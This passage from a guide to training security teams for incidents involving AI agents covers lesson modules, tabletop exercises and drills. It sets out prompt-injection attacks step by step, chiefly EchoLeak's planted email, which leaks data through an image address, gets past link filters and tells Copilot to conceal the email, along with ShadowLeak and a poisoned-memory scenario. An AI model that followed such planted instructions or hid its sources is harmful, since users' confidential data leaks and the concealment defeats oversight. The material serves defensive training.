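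These two cases are useful to compare. In both, the attackers abused tokens held by a supplier, and the customers at risk had done nothing unusual. But the right first step for a customer differs. Revoking the token would stop the Drift attackers, while the Amazon Q extension could still delete files on a developer's laptop until someone removed it. Learners who can explain why understand the difference between stealing an agent's credentials and tampering with the agent itself.

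Neither case teaches staff to find an instruction planted in something an agent has read, which is the skill the shop's analysts need most. Few victims have published a full account of such an attack, so trainers will mostly have to rely on reproduced attacks and on demonstrations of flaws such as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They will also need to tell the class which of the two they are using.

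## Building the lesson modules

An analyst can learn from EchoLeak how to find a planted instruction, but not how to revoke a token or what to tell a customer. A course therefore needs several lessons, each building on the last.

### Six modules

The sequence starts with two background lessons, then follows the order in which a team needs the skills during an incident. Each module takes about 90 minutes.

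| Module | Objective | Practical task | Pass mark | Usual misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How an agent works | Say what enters an agent's context and what the agent can reach | Label the source of each piece of text in an ordinary trace, and list the tools the agent could have used | Every source right and no tool missing | "The agent can only do what its instructions allow." Its permissions set the limit |
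| 2. How attackers use it | Predict how outside text could become a harmful action | For three agents, say whether an emailed instruction could leak data, and which ability to remove to prevent it | All three right | "Planted text looks strange." It can read like routine office mail |
| 3. Reading a trace | Find what the agent read before a suspicious action, and decide whether it was the cause | Mark up six recorded traces, two with planted instructions | Both found, the other four closed | "The last thing it read was the cause." The cause may be an old memory entry |
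| 4. Containment | Stop the harm and keep the evidence | Disable one tool and revoke a token on a test agent | Within the playbook's time limit, the tool and the old token both fail and the saved trace opens | "Stopping the agent shuts out the attacker." A stolen token still works |
| 5. Evidence and recovery | Find everything the planted text affected, and restore a clean agent | Follow a false memory entry through 20 recorded tickets, then remove it | Every affected ticket listed, and the agent no longer repeats the falsehood | "Deleting the email ends the attack." Copies may remain in memory and summaries |
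| 6. Communication | Separate what the team knows from what it suspects | Write a summary for lawyers and a message to a customer from the same evidence | A colleague can find evidence for every factual statement | "We found no sign of theft, so there was none" |

The six modules take nine hours, which is a lot for a team that works shifts. The practical tasks can double as entry tests, so an analyst who passes one can skip that module. Lawyers and executives mainly need modules 1 and 6. Employees who approve an agent's actions need a short version of module 1 and some practice reporting problems.

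In module 3, the trainer shouldn't say how many of the six traces contain planted text. A learner who knows there are two has a 1 in 15 chance of passing by guessing, compared with 1 in 64 for a learner who doesn't know and tosses a coin for each trace.

### Attacks first or traces first

University courses tend to teach attacks early. Purdue University's seminar syllabus, *AI Agentic Security*, covers prompt injection right after the foundations and incident response eighth out of ten topics. This order suits students who may later design agents. People who have written a malicious email themselves also understand that an attacker can phrase one in countless ways.

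A SOC analyst may never attack an agent but will read traces every week. An analyst who spends most of a course on attacks may also learn to look for the tricks that worked in class. Starting with traces avoids this, but beginners who have never seen an attack don't know what to look for and may flag every odd sentence.

*OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) combines the two. In its three-hour workshop, participants trace an agent's decisions and tool calls, exploit the agent, then detect the malicious behaviour in event logs and set rules to prevent it. Neither outline is evidence that its order works better. A reasonable compromise for a SOC is to demonstrate one attack in module 2, move quickly to traces, and leave longer practice at attacking to the engineers who run the agents.

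### Live lab or recorded traces

In a live lab, learners work on a running test agent. With recorded traces, they work on files that the trainer saved earlier.

Recordings are better for modules 3 and 5 because every learner gets the same evidence, so scores can be compared between people and from year to year. A live attack may fail. If it works 60% of the time and ten pairs each run it once, about four pairs will have nothing to investigate.

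Learners need a live agent to practise containment, because with a recording they can't discover that a token they tried to revoke still works. They can use the test copy from the playbook's timed trial, provided that it has no connection to outside systems.

Live work also requires more of learners than reading a recorded trace, which a help-desk employee joining a SOC could do on the first day. *Noctua* (2026), the outline of a 16-week graduate course on agent security, gives 70% of its time to labs and has students build working tools before they study the theory in depth. It requires Python, experience with web APIs, and ten to twelve hours of work a week.

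### What happened in EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security built an attack that could steal this material. The fullest first-hand account is by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open a link or approve anything. The attack ran as follows:

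1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions in the email read like a request to a person and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions lets them through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question. The email touches on many common workplace topics, so Copilot retrieves it along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential text. Another filter should remove outside links, but it doesn't recognise the format of this one.
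4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. A browser rule blocks unknown sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service contacts the attacker's server and delivers the text.
5. The answer doesn't mention the email, because the instructions tell Copilot not to.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that the victim would see only what looked like a broken image.

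Researchers found EchoLeak, and no attack on a real customer is known. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft runs the service, so it could check far more records than any customer. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711.

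Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle, which a class could easily take to mean that somebody lost data. The trainer should explain that EchoLeak affected a real product, but no attacker used it to steal data. The trainer should also explain that the flaw's severity scores differ. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

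### A 90-minute lesson on EchoLeak

The lesson belongs in module 3. The researchers had no victim, so there are no victim's logs to hand out, and the trainer has to make an evidence pack and label it as invented. In this version, an email from an unknown consultancy arrives on Monday afternoon. On Tuesday at 09:30, an employee asks Copilot how much parental leave the company offers. The pack contains:

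- the consultancy's email, with the planted instructions paraphrased so that nobody can reuse them
- the employee's question, and Copilot's answer both as it looked on screen and as raw text
- the list of items that Copilot retrieved: the leave policy, a confidential chat about redundancies, and the consultancy's email
- the company's web log, which shows a request to a Microsoft Teams address just after the answer appeared
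- a badly written email from a recruiter, which Copilot did not retrieve

The recruiter's email is there to catch learners who choose the strangest text without checking whether the agent read it.

A real company might have had less evidence. If its web log recorded only site names, the theft would look like ordinary Teams traffic. The company would also have no log of the request from Microsoft's service to the attacker's server.

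| Minutes | What the class does |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The trainer explains what Copilot can read and says that EchoLeak was a researchers' finding |
| 10–20 | Learners see only the employee's screen, with its correct answer and broken image. Each writes down which records they would ask for |
| 20–45 | Pairs get the evidence pack and answer the six questions below |
| 45–60 | The class checks its answers against the model answers |
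| 60–80 | Each learner works alone on a different case |
| 80–90 | The class sets the two cases side by side and says what they have in common |

The questions go from what the employee saw back to the cause, then forward to the response:

1. **Did the employee do anything unsafe?** No. They asked an ordinary question and clicked nothing, so more training for that employee would not have helped.
2. **What did Copilot read before it answered, and which item came from outside?** It read the policy, the chat and the consultancy's email. Only the email came from outside.
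3. **What is in the answer that the employee didn't ask for?** An image whose address contains a sentence from the redundancy chat.
4. **How did the data leave?** The browser loaded the image through a Teams service, which passed the request to an outside server. Copilot never sent a message, so turning off a mail-sending tool would not have stopped the leak.
5. **What else might have leaked?** Anything in the context of that session, including the earlier conversation and every retrieved file. The image address shows what left in this request. The team doesn't yet know whether the same email reached other employees' sessions.
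6. **What should the team do first?** Save the answer, the retrieval list and the web log. Move every copy of the email to quarantine, close open Copilot sessions that may contain it, and suspend Copilot for the people who received it. Call Microsoft, because only Microsoft can repair the service.

A good written answer might be: "At 09:30 on Tuesday, an outside email caused Copilot to put confidential text into an image address. The browser then sent that text out through a Microsoft service. We have the address and know which sentence it contained. We are checking who else received the email, and we can't yet rule out other leaks."

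Learners often ask which setting would have prevented the attack. Ravia knew of none that an administrator could have used. Reddy and Gujral offer a table of defences, including stricter browser rules and keeping outside email away from questions about internal matters. Their text refers to "our tests", but they say they ran no experiments, so a trainer should present the table as reasoned suggestions.

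### Testing the same idea on another case

Learners can do well on the EchoLeak exercise just by remembering that the data left through an image. ShadowLeak, which researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, can be used to test whether they understand more than that. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes the attack. A user connects ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to a Gmail account and lets it browse the web. An attacker sends an email containing instructions that are invisible to a human reader. The agent follows them, finds sensitive data in the inbox and visits a web address that carries the data to the attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. ShadowLeak was a demonstration, and there is no known campaign using it against real users.

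This attack differs from EchoLeak in its vendor, its mail system and the route the stolen data takes out. The evidence also differs because the agent browses from OpenAI's servers, so the theft may leave no trace in the user's browser or the company's logs.

Learners get a paragraph about the user's setup, the visible part of the email and a clean company web log. To pass, they have to make four points:

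- The email was the outside text that gave the instructions.
- The agent could read private mail at the same time.
- The agent's own web browsing carried the data out.
- The clean web log doesn't show that nothing left, so the team must ask OpenAI for records and disconnect the agent from Gmail.

A trainee who searches the log for a Teams address has remembered the details of EchoLeak but not the reasoning. If a trainee makes the first three points but then declares the company safe, they need more practice with evidence, probably in module 5.

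### Matching attack steps to log sources

Investigators also need to know which system holds the record of each step. Microsoft published a useful scenario for teaching this in March 2026. A finance analyst receives a link to an article on a trusted news site. The link ends with a # followed by text telling an AI tool to summarise the article as highly negative. The analyst summarises the page with an AI tool the company hasn't approved. The tool puts the whole link into its prompt, and the summary comes out slanted. No data leaves the company, but the analyst could make a bad decision.

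| Step in the attack | Where Microsoft looks | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst opens the link and the summariser reads the page | Defender for Cloud Apps and Purview | Which unapproved AI tool was in use, and which sensitive files were part of the work |
| The hidden text slants the summary | Purview's data-loss logs and the CloudAppEvents log | Whether the tool handled sensitive data or behaved unusually |
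| The tool might try to open confidential documents | Entra ID, which controls access | Whether the tool or device was allowed in |
| The team investigates | Sentinel, which combines logs, and Purview's audit logs | The order of links, prompts and documents |

The hidden text itself is harder to find. It comes after the # sign in the link, and browsers don't send that part to the website, so the site's logs won't contain it. A company's network logs probably won't either. The text is still in the email that delivered the link and in the summariser's prompt, but the company may have no right to see that prompt because it never approved the tool. A trainer can hand out the website's log first and ask trainees why nothing in it looks wrong.

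Microsoft, which sells the products in the table, says that with its controls in place "hidden instructions cannot mislead summaries", but the scenario is an illustration and includes no test. A slanted summary may produce no alert, in which case somebody has to compare it with the article.

Companies that use other products can keep the left-hand column and fill in the other columns from their own systems. If a cell is empty, the team needs to either switch on a log or ask a supplier about it.

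### Language models as simulated colleagues

Investigators ask other people for information, which is awkward to practise when the trainer has to play all of those people. *EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to play them instead. It is a simulated SOC that runs in a web browser and sends the same stream of alerts to up to 15 teams. The alerts cover familiar problems such as suspicious logins, malware and data theft, but not attacks on AI agents.

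Students can question five simulated colleagues: a triage analyst, local IT, the network team, the identity team and an incident lead. Ordinary software sets whether each alert is real, creates matching logs and gives each colleague a few findings. The language model only turns those findings into conversation. Its instructions forbid it to reveal whether the alert is real or to confirm a student's conclusion. For a suspicious login, the identity colleague might mention several failed attempts followed by a successful one and suggest checking the login records.

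Higgins and colleagues tested EduSOC in 90-minute sessions with 50 university students. The students answered the same ten multiple-choice questions before and after.

| Group | Knowledge, out of 10 | Confidence, out of 5 | Engagement, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 management undergraduates | 7.18 to 7.27 | 3.02 to 3.64 | 4.61 |
| 20 IT and management undergraduates | 6.60 to 6.90 | 3.14 to 3.51 | 4.63 |
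| 19 security postgraduates | 6.00 to 7.95 | 3.29 to 3.56 | 4.38 |
| All 50 | 6.50 to 7.38 | 3.17 to 3.56 | 4.53 |

The postgraduates accounted for about 84% of the total improvement in knowledge, but they gained the least confidence and gave the lowest engagement score. The management students learned almost nothing, the least of any group, yet gained the most confidence. A trainer who relied on feedback forms would have concluded that the lesson worked best for the management students.

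Even the knowledge gain is uncertain. The study had no comparison group and no later test, and students may do better on questions they have already seen. The postgraduates also started with the lowest scores, so they had more room to improve. Still, the pattern fits the idea that beginners need some explanation before they investigate, which is a reason to teach modules 1 and 2 before trace-reading.

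The quiz also measures skill only indirectly. EduSOC stores each team's verdict on each alert and has the correct answers, so an instructor could count missed attacks and false alarms. The published results come from quizzes and surveys, so they don't show whether students investigated better by the end.

A company could adapt the design for the EchoLeak lesson, with a simulated mail administrator, a web-log specialist and a Microsoft support engineer. Some EduSOC students complained of vague or inconsistent replies, and Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that instructions alone can't guarantee a model's behaviour. Keeping the verdict out of the model's context is safer, because the model then can't reveal it. The trainer should also try to coax the answer out of each simulated colleague before class.

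### Practice agents and games

In a capture-the-flag game, players break into a practice system and collect a hidden code, or flag, as proof. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* describes a deliberately vulnerable agent in a mock financial company. FinBot began with attacks that change an agent's goal and went live as a public platform by April 2026, according to the project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026).

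FinBot can also supply material for trace-reading. *OWASP Agentic Top 10, Seen in Action*, a talk listed on Sessionize, uses it to reproduce goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning, and shows how each appears in traces. The talk presents these as short exercises companies can run for their own staff. A trainer could have engineers carry out the attacks, then give the saved traces to analysts who haven't seen the game.

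Capturing a flag shows that a player found one way in, perhaps by trying variations until one worked, but not that they could recognise the same attack in a log or stop it. For analysts, the trainer can instead award points for skills such as identifying the text that caused a transfer and blocking the next transfer without losing the trace.

Attendance figures are an even weaker measure of skill. *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker* (Uchibeke) describes a six-day public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which players made 4,524 attempts to trick AI banking agents into unauthorised transfers, or about four attempts each. The numbers show that people will readily attack a bank's agent for money, and the attempts could be a good source of realistic attack text. Measuring what the players learned would require testing them before and after the contest on an unfamiliar agent.

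### Keeping lessons current

Copilot's history shows how quickly a lesson can become wrong. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in which an email led Copilot to hide inbox data in a link, which the user had to click for the data to leave. The Next Web describes Reprompt, a later one-click attack on the personal version of Copilot. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click attacks from the research team that found EchoLeak and is now part of the security vendor Cato Networks. The details of ReLeak below come from *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

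| Attack | How the data left | When Microsoft fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw found in February 2024 | A link that the user clicked | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | An image fetched through Teams | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | An attack that needed one click | January 2026 |
| ReLeak | An image fetched through Bing, a link inside a file that Copilot created, or code that Copilot ran | September to November 2026 |

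The questions about what the agent read, what else it could see and how data could get out would have worked each time the attacks changed. A narrower lesson written in July 2024 might have told staff they were safe if they didn't click links in Copilot's answers, but six months later EchoLeak needed no click. A lesson written after EchoLeak might have told analysts to search for image requests to Teams, which would miss all three ReLeak attacks.

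ReLeak is also good practice for learners who fail the ShadowLeak case, because the product is the same and only the way the data gets out changes. Cato knows of no affected customers, so the trainer should introduce ReLeak as another finding by researchers.

Every lesson needs a named owner, a deputy, and an expiry date on its first slide. After that date, nobody should teach the lesson until the owner renews it. Three months is a sensible limit for a lesson that includes screenshots, commands or a named product, and a year for one that teaches only the reasoning. The owner should also review a lesson early if the organisation changes the agent's model, tools or permissions. Any statement of "no known exploitation" needs a date, since people may discover that an attacker used a flaw long after it was fixed.

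Renewing a technical lesson means rerunning the attack on a test copy of the organisation's agent, with the current model and invented data. The lesson's owner might run it 50 times and record the date, model version, settings and number of successes. If the attack still works, the organisation has a live weakness, and the engineers need to hear about it before the next class is taught. If all 50 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the owner should put the number of attempts on the slide and not claim that the attack is impossible.

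Teams still need this check after a supplier issues a fix. Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak* argues that the EchoLeak vulnerability showed the same techniques still worked on Copilot almost a year after researchers disclosed that route.

Customers can't reinstall the old version of a hosted product such as Copilot. The owner can try the attack on the current version in a test account, if the supplier's rules allow it. For teaching, the owner can keep a recorded trace or a practice agent with the old weakness. Reddy and Gujral plan to release an open-source imitation of Copilot for this purpose. Learners can then see the attack succeed on the imitation and fail on the real product, and work out which safeguard stopped it.

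## Running tabletop exercises and technical drills

Analysts, engineers, lawyers and managers need to practise together because, during an incident, they have to pass work to each other while the facts keep changing. Lessons don't give them this practice, since each learner works on a prepared problem with a trainer nearby.

### What each format can test

In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through its response to an unfolding scenario. Nobody touches a system, so the exercise mainly tests decisions, such as whether the person with authority to switch off an agent will do so before anyone knows the cause. In a technical drill, staff carry out response tasks on a test system. In a no-notice exercise, responders face a simulated incident without being told about it beforehand. Of the three, only this format tests whether they would spot an attack during ordinary work.

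| Format | What it tests | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Decisions, authority and communication | Two hours for eight people is 16 working hours, plus planning | People say what they would do, and nobody finds out whether it works |
| Technical drill | Skill with real tools | An engineer has to build a test agent and reset it for each group | Staff already know there is something to find |
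| No-notice exercise | Detection, and the first call for help | Someone to stage it, senior approval, and the time of everyone who responds | It can disrupt real work. If nobody notices the attack, the later steps go untested |

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes tabletops as taking much less work than technical exercises on a simulated network, and as also relevant to less technical roles such as IT management. Software may reduce the work further. *AgentBnB* (2025) describes a browser-based tabletop supported by language models. A small pilot with graduate students showed that it could be run, but did not show that it improves a company's response.

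Tabletop exercises cost little, but they can give a team false confidence. A commander can say "we revoke the token" in two seconds and move on, but in a drill the engineer may need 20 minutes to find out which token the agent uses.

*Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) argues that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and response plans alone leave blind spots. The surprise attacks staged by Stevens and colleagues support this, since a discussion would probably not have shown that a junior analyst could overlook an alert for two weeks. But realistic exercises are expensive, so it makes sense to first find the faults that a tabletop exercise can reveal, such as a team not knowing who is allowed to stop the agent.

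A no-notice exercise also needs safeguards. At least two managers should know about it, so one can step in before a responder shuts down a live service or notifies a regulator. The attack should use invented customers and have an end date. For a tabletop, the planner has to keep the scenario secret. CISA (2023) publishes a step-by-step handbook for tabletop planners and tells them not to give the handbook to the players.

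### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative exercises

In June 2024, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with private companies, ran what CISA called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The four-hour exercise brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Participating companies included Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

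The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA kept the details private at the time, which Axios described as standard practice for tabletops. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* has since made the first scenario available for others to use. It describes a multi-stage incident and lists three objectives: to examine how companies respond, find weaknesses in response plans, and work out what companies and governments should tell each other.

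A second exercise, held in September 2024 at Scale AI's San Francisco offices, simulated an incident in financial services. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators used the exercise to test a draft of a collaboration playbook, which CISA published in January 2025.

The clearest changes were in communication. CISA learned from the first exercise whom to contact inside the companies, according to Axios. The finished playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and weaknesses, what information to include, and what CISA may do with it. A company with a hijacked agent could use the playbook to decide what to tell the government, but would still need its own procedure for cutting off the agent. CISA also aimed to find weaknesses in companies' own response plans, but its summary of the series doesn't identify the weaknesses found or state whether anyone fixed them.

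### In-Q-Tel's role-play

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, has a shorter exercise. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a fictional AI tool for detecting deepfakes, just as officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The players have to make decisions about a system they no longer fully trust.

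This scenario has no attacker, so teams can't use it to practice finding a planted instruction. They can use it to practice the hardest part of the first hour, when they have to act without knowing the cause. Brennen says it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment that covers what to do with it in the meantime. For an agent, the plan could specify which tools stay on, who checks the agent's work and when the team will revisit the decision.

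In-Q-Tel focuses on failures without attackers partly because of a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before companies gave language models email accounts and payment tools, so the percentage is weak evidence about agents today. It is still a good reason to include a malfunction or a false alarm in an exercise.

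### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

Governments and industry groups have held many large exercises since then, but hijacked agents are hard to find in the published scenarios. When AI appears, it is usually a tool used by the attacker or the defender.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members after criminals had used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a half-day event where 14 technology executives discussed an enemy using AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber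 Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia brought AI agents into training for offensive operations.

The G7 countries also plan tabletop exercises on AI cyberattacks against banks, according to Sellers' *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026). As of mid-October, officials had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

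Other large exercises focused on different problems. Nearly 1,000 people took part in a November 2025 exercise run by SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association. The scenario included a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a financial institution that others depend on, and a state-backed cyberattack (SIFMA, 2026). FS-ISAC's *Steel Resolve Exercise*, held for financial firms in July 2026, was about compromised hardware. NATO's Locked Shields added an election system to defend, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026).

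The closest match is *AI Incident Response Exercise*, a handout for a two-hour classroom exercise. A finance department finds that an employee's equipment budget shows a negative balance, and mixed teams of leaders, engineers, security staff and policy specialists have 70 minutes to investigate, 10 to prepare a presentation and 40 to present. The mix of roles is good, and so is starting from an accounting discrepancy. But the alert at the top of the handout lists the incident type as suspected prompt injection with unauthorised tool use, so the players never have to work that out.

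SimSpace's *Exposing AI Agent Failure Modes Through Structured Cyber Exercises* describes attacks on agents in a simulated network. SimSpace, which sells such networks, collects prompts, reasoning traces and tool calls from each run. These records would be useful to engineers securing an agent. The exercises mainly test the agent, so a company would have to add alerts, deadlines and decisions to test its staff.

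Companies rarely publish their exercises, so they may have rehearsed a hijacked agent in private. A security team will probably have to write its own exercise for this scenario.

### How often to run them

CoSAI recommends four kinds of exercise, along with regular checks of each person's skills.

| Exercise | What it involves | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercises | Discussing AI attacks with several departments, and rotating the type of attack | Quarterly |
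| Technical drills | Practising log analysis, containment and recovery, and measuring response times | None given |
| Cross-functional exercises | Simulating an incident with everyone involved, including escalation and notices to regulators | None given |
| Adversarial simulations | Having a team play the attacker, using techniques from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue | None given |

CoSAI gives no reason for the quarterly interval and cites no study. It may have chosen a quarter because it fits the business calendar. CoSAI sorts AI incidents into five categories, so a team that practiced one category each quarter would return to the one that includes prompt injection only once every 15 months.

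Research on cardiopulmonary resuscitation gives a rough idea of how practice intervals affect a hands-on skill. In a 2019 trial, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellent resuscitation, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of the other groups. The monthly group was clearly ahead, but the differences among the other three could be due to chance. Resuscitation is very different from revoking a token, so this trial alone doesn't justify a monthly interval for security teams. But it suggests that hands-on tasks may need more frequent practice than CoSAI's tabletops would provide.

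Tabletops are worth repeating because they test who decides and whom they call, and those answers go out of date when people change jobs or the agent gets a new tool. A reasonable schedule would be a tabletop every six months and after any such change, plus a 20-minute drill on one task each month. With eight people at each two-hour tabletop and four at each drill, this takes 48 hours of staff time a year if no changes require extra tabletops, compared with 64 for quarterly tabletops alone.

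SANS, which sells security training, suggests drills such as timing how long a team takes to trace a service account or replace every credential. It also proposes a tabletop exercise with several incidents at once.

### An exercise for the shop's support agent

The online shop's team has already rehearsed false refunds, so a second exercise should use an attack that blocking refunds won't stop. In the scenario, a stranger emailed the support agent an hour before the exercise starts. The email made the agent save a note saying that the sender is a delivery partner who may have the address for any order number they quote. The stranger has since obtained six customers' addresses by guessing order numbers.

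The exercise combines a tabletop with a drill. Decision-makers sit together while an analyst, a responder and an engineer work on a test copy of the agent. The copy already holds 40 tickets from the past hour, and a script sends a new one every 90 seconds. Play lasts 70 minutes, followed by a 30-minute discussion. The facilitator introduces each development at its scheduled time, whether or not the team has dealt with the previous one.

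| Minute | Development | Decision | Who decides | A sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One card has received two refunds for orders paid for with another card | Escalate or close the alert | SOC analyst | Close it. Support staff approved both refunds because the customer's old card had expired |
| 10 | A customer complains that a caller knew her address and what she had ordered | Whether to treat the agent as the source | SOC analyst | Yes, and rate the incident as high. The agent opened her order while answering someone else's email |
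| 20 | The support manager says a sale starts in ten minutes and asks to keep the agent running | What to switch off | Incident commander | Order look-ups. Support staff take the tickets that need one |
| 35 | The commander becomes unreachable. An engineer offers to clear the agent's memory and have it fully working in five minutes | Clear the memory now, or copy it first | Deputy commander | Copy it first, because it shows when the false note appeared |
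| 50 | A journalist says 500 addresses have leaked and plans to publish in half an hour | What to say in reply | Executive, advised by legal and communications staff | Confirm a leak and an investigation. Give no total until reviewers have read the traces |

The refund alert is the false alarm. Without it, a team could get an excellent containment time by shutting down the agent at every alert. It also looks like the attack the team rehearsed, so it tests whether the analyst checks the records or just recognises the pattern. The next exercise should put the false alarm somewhere else, or players will learn to ignore the first alert.

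An observer who isn't playing fills in the scoring sheet. The results here are invented to show how to read it.

| Measure | How to count it | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to recognise | From the complaint until the analyst names the agent as the source | 10 | 14 |
| Minutes to contain | From the complaint until a test email quoting an order number gets no address | 20 | 31 |
| Share of traces preserved | Complete traces in the evidence store, divided by all those the agent produced before containment | 100% | 58 of 67, or 87% |
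| False alarm | The analyst closes it with a correct reason, and the agent keeps running | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions by the right person | Decisions made by the person named in the playbook or a deputy | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

This team took 17 minutes to contain the agent after recognising the problem. The observer's notes should show what happened in that time. If the engineer was looking for the right setting, more drills will help. If everyone was waiting for the commander to answer the phone, the shop needs to change who can give the order. Over the whole 31 minutes, the agent handled about 20 more tickets and could have leaked another address in any of them.

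The percentage of traces saved can be misleading. A team that saved 66 of the 67 would score 99%, but if the missing trace contained the stranger's first email, investigators couldn't show how the attack began. The facilitator should therefore list the essential items in advance, including that email and a copy of the memory, and score each one separately.

With enough people, the shop can run two teams at once. *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (2026) describes student tabletop exercises in which teams sit at separate tables in one room and work independently on the same tasks. If one team switches off order look-ups and the other blocks refunds, the playbook is probably unclear about which to choose.

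### How exercises go wrong

Some exercises are written so that the team can't fail. The clues point to one answer, the facilitator helps whenever the discussion slows down, and every phone call gets through. One sign of this is a report that praises the team and lists no faults in the playbook. Another is that all the evidence the team asked for was available. The planner can avoid writing such an exercise by making at least one log unavailable and deciding beforehand, in writing, what would count as a failure. The facilitator should also record every hint, since a decision made after a hint shows little about what the team would do without one.

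Absent decision-makers are easy to spot in the observer's notes, because players say "we would escalate that" and move on as if someone had agreed. Sometimes an executive sends an assistant who can't approve anything. The facilitator should stop and ask who makes the decision, by name, then call that person. If they don't answer, the exercise clock keeps running. Removing the commander at minute 35 similarly tests whether the deputy knows they have the authority to act. If an executive can't attend the whole exercise, it is better to book them for the 15 minutes when their decision is needed than to have someone else guess what they would say.

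Many exercises produce a good list of problems that nobody then fixes. After the Army's tabletop, the general in charge of its cyber command took away 19 items for reflection and improvement. That may mean the discussion was productive, but it doesn't show what the Army did next. In a company, the first sign that a problem won't get fixed is an action with no owner or deadline. The second is the same problem appearing in the next report six months later.

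CoSAI recommends giving actions owners and deadlines after a real incident and tracking them until they are complete, and the same rule works for exercises. "Improve escalation" is too vague to complete, but the shop can test "The deputy commander can switch off order look-ups without calling anyone" in five minutes. The owner should close the action only after the deputy has done it on the test agent, and the next exercise should begin with any open actions.

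## Choosing courses and certifications

An outside course is worth buying if it teaches some of the tasks that a team's members did slowly or got wrong in an exercise. Several courses now deal specifically with AI agents, but most concentrate on attacking agents or building safeguards and spend little time on what to do after an attack succeeds.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Four courses are mainly about agents. SANS's *SEC546* teaches experienced defenders to secure agents in live use. Practical DevSecOps' *Certified Agentic AI Security Expert (CAASE)* combines attack and defence and ends with a practical exam. In DEF CON's *AI Agent Security Masterclass*, held at the hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, students attacked an agent and then fixed it. Learning Tree's *Agentic Security* covers using agents for security work as well as securing them.

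Other courses and certificates cover AI security more broadly. SANS's *SEC411* is an introduction for security staff with no AI background. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* is for people who manage AI risk, and CompTIA's *SecAI+* is for security staff with about two years' experience. AAISM is for managers, and ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?* says candidates must already hold a general security certificate, either CISM or CISSP. GIAC, the certification body linked to SANS, offers GAIPS for people who build or audit AI software. OffSec's *AI-300* trains people to attack AI systems and leads to the OSAI+ certificate. Caltech runs a course for company teams.

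The table relies on the providers' own pages, which describe the courses but don't establish whether they work. A few details come from training companies: the SecAI+ price from ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+*, AAISM's fees from Trainocate's *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*, and the length of TAISE from Learning Tree's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certification*. The shares on agents and on incident response are rough because they are based on counts of labs or topics in each outline, and one lab may take much longer than another.

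| Course or certificate | Intended role | Length | Price | Share on agents | Share on response | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
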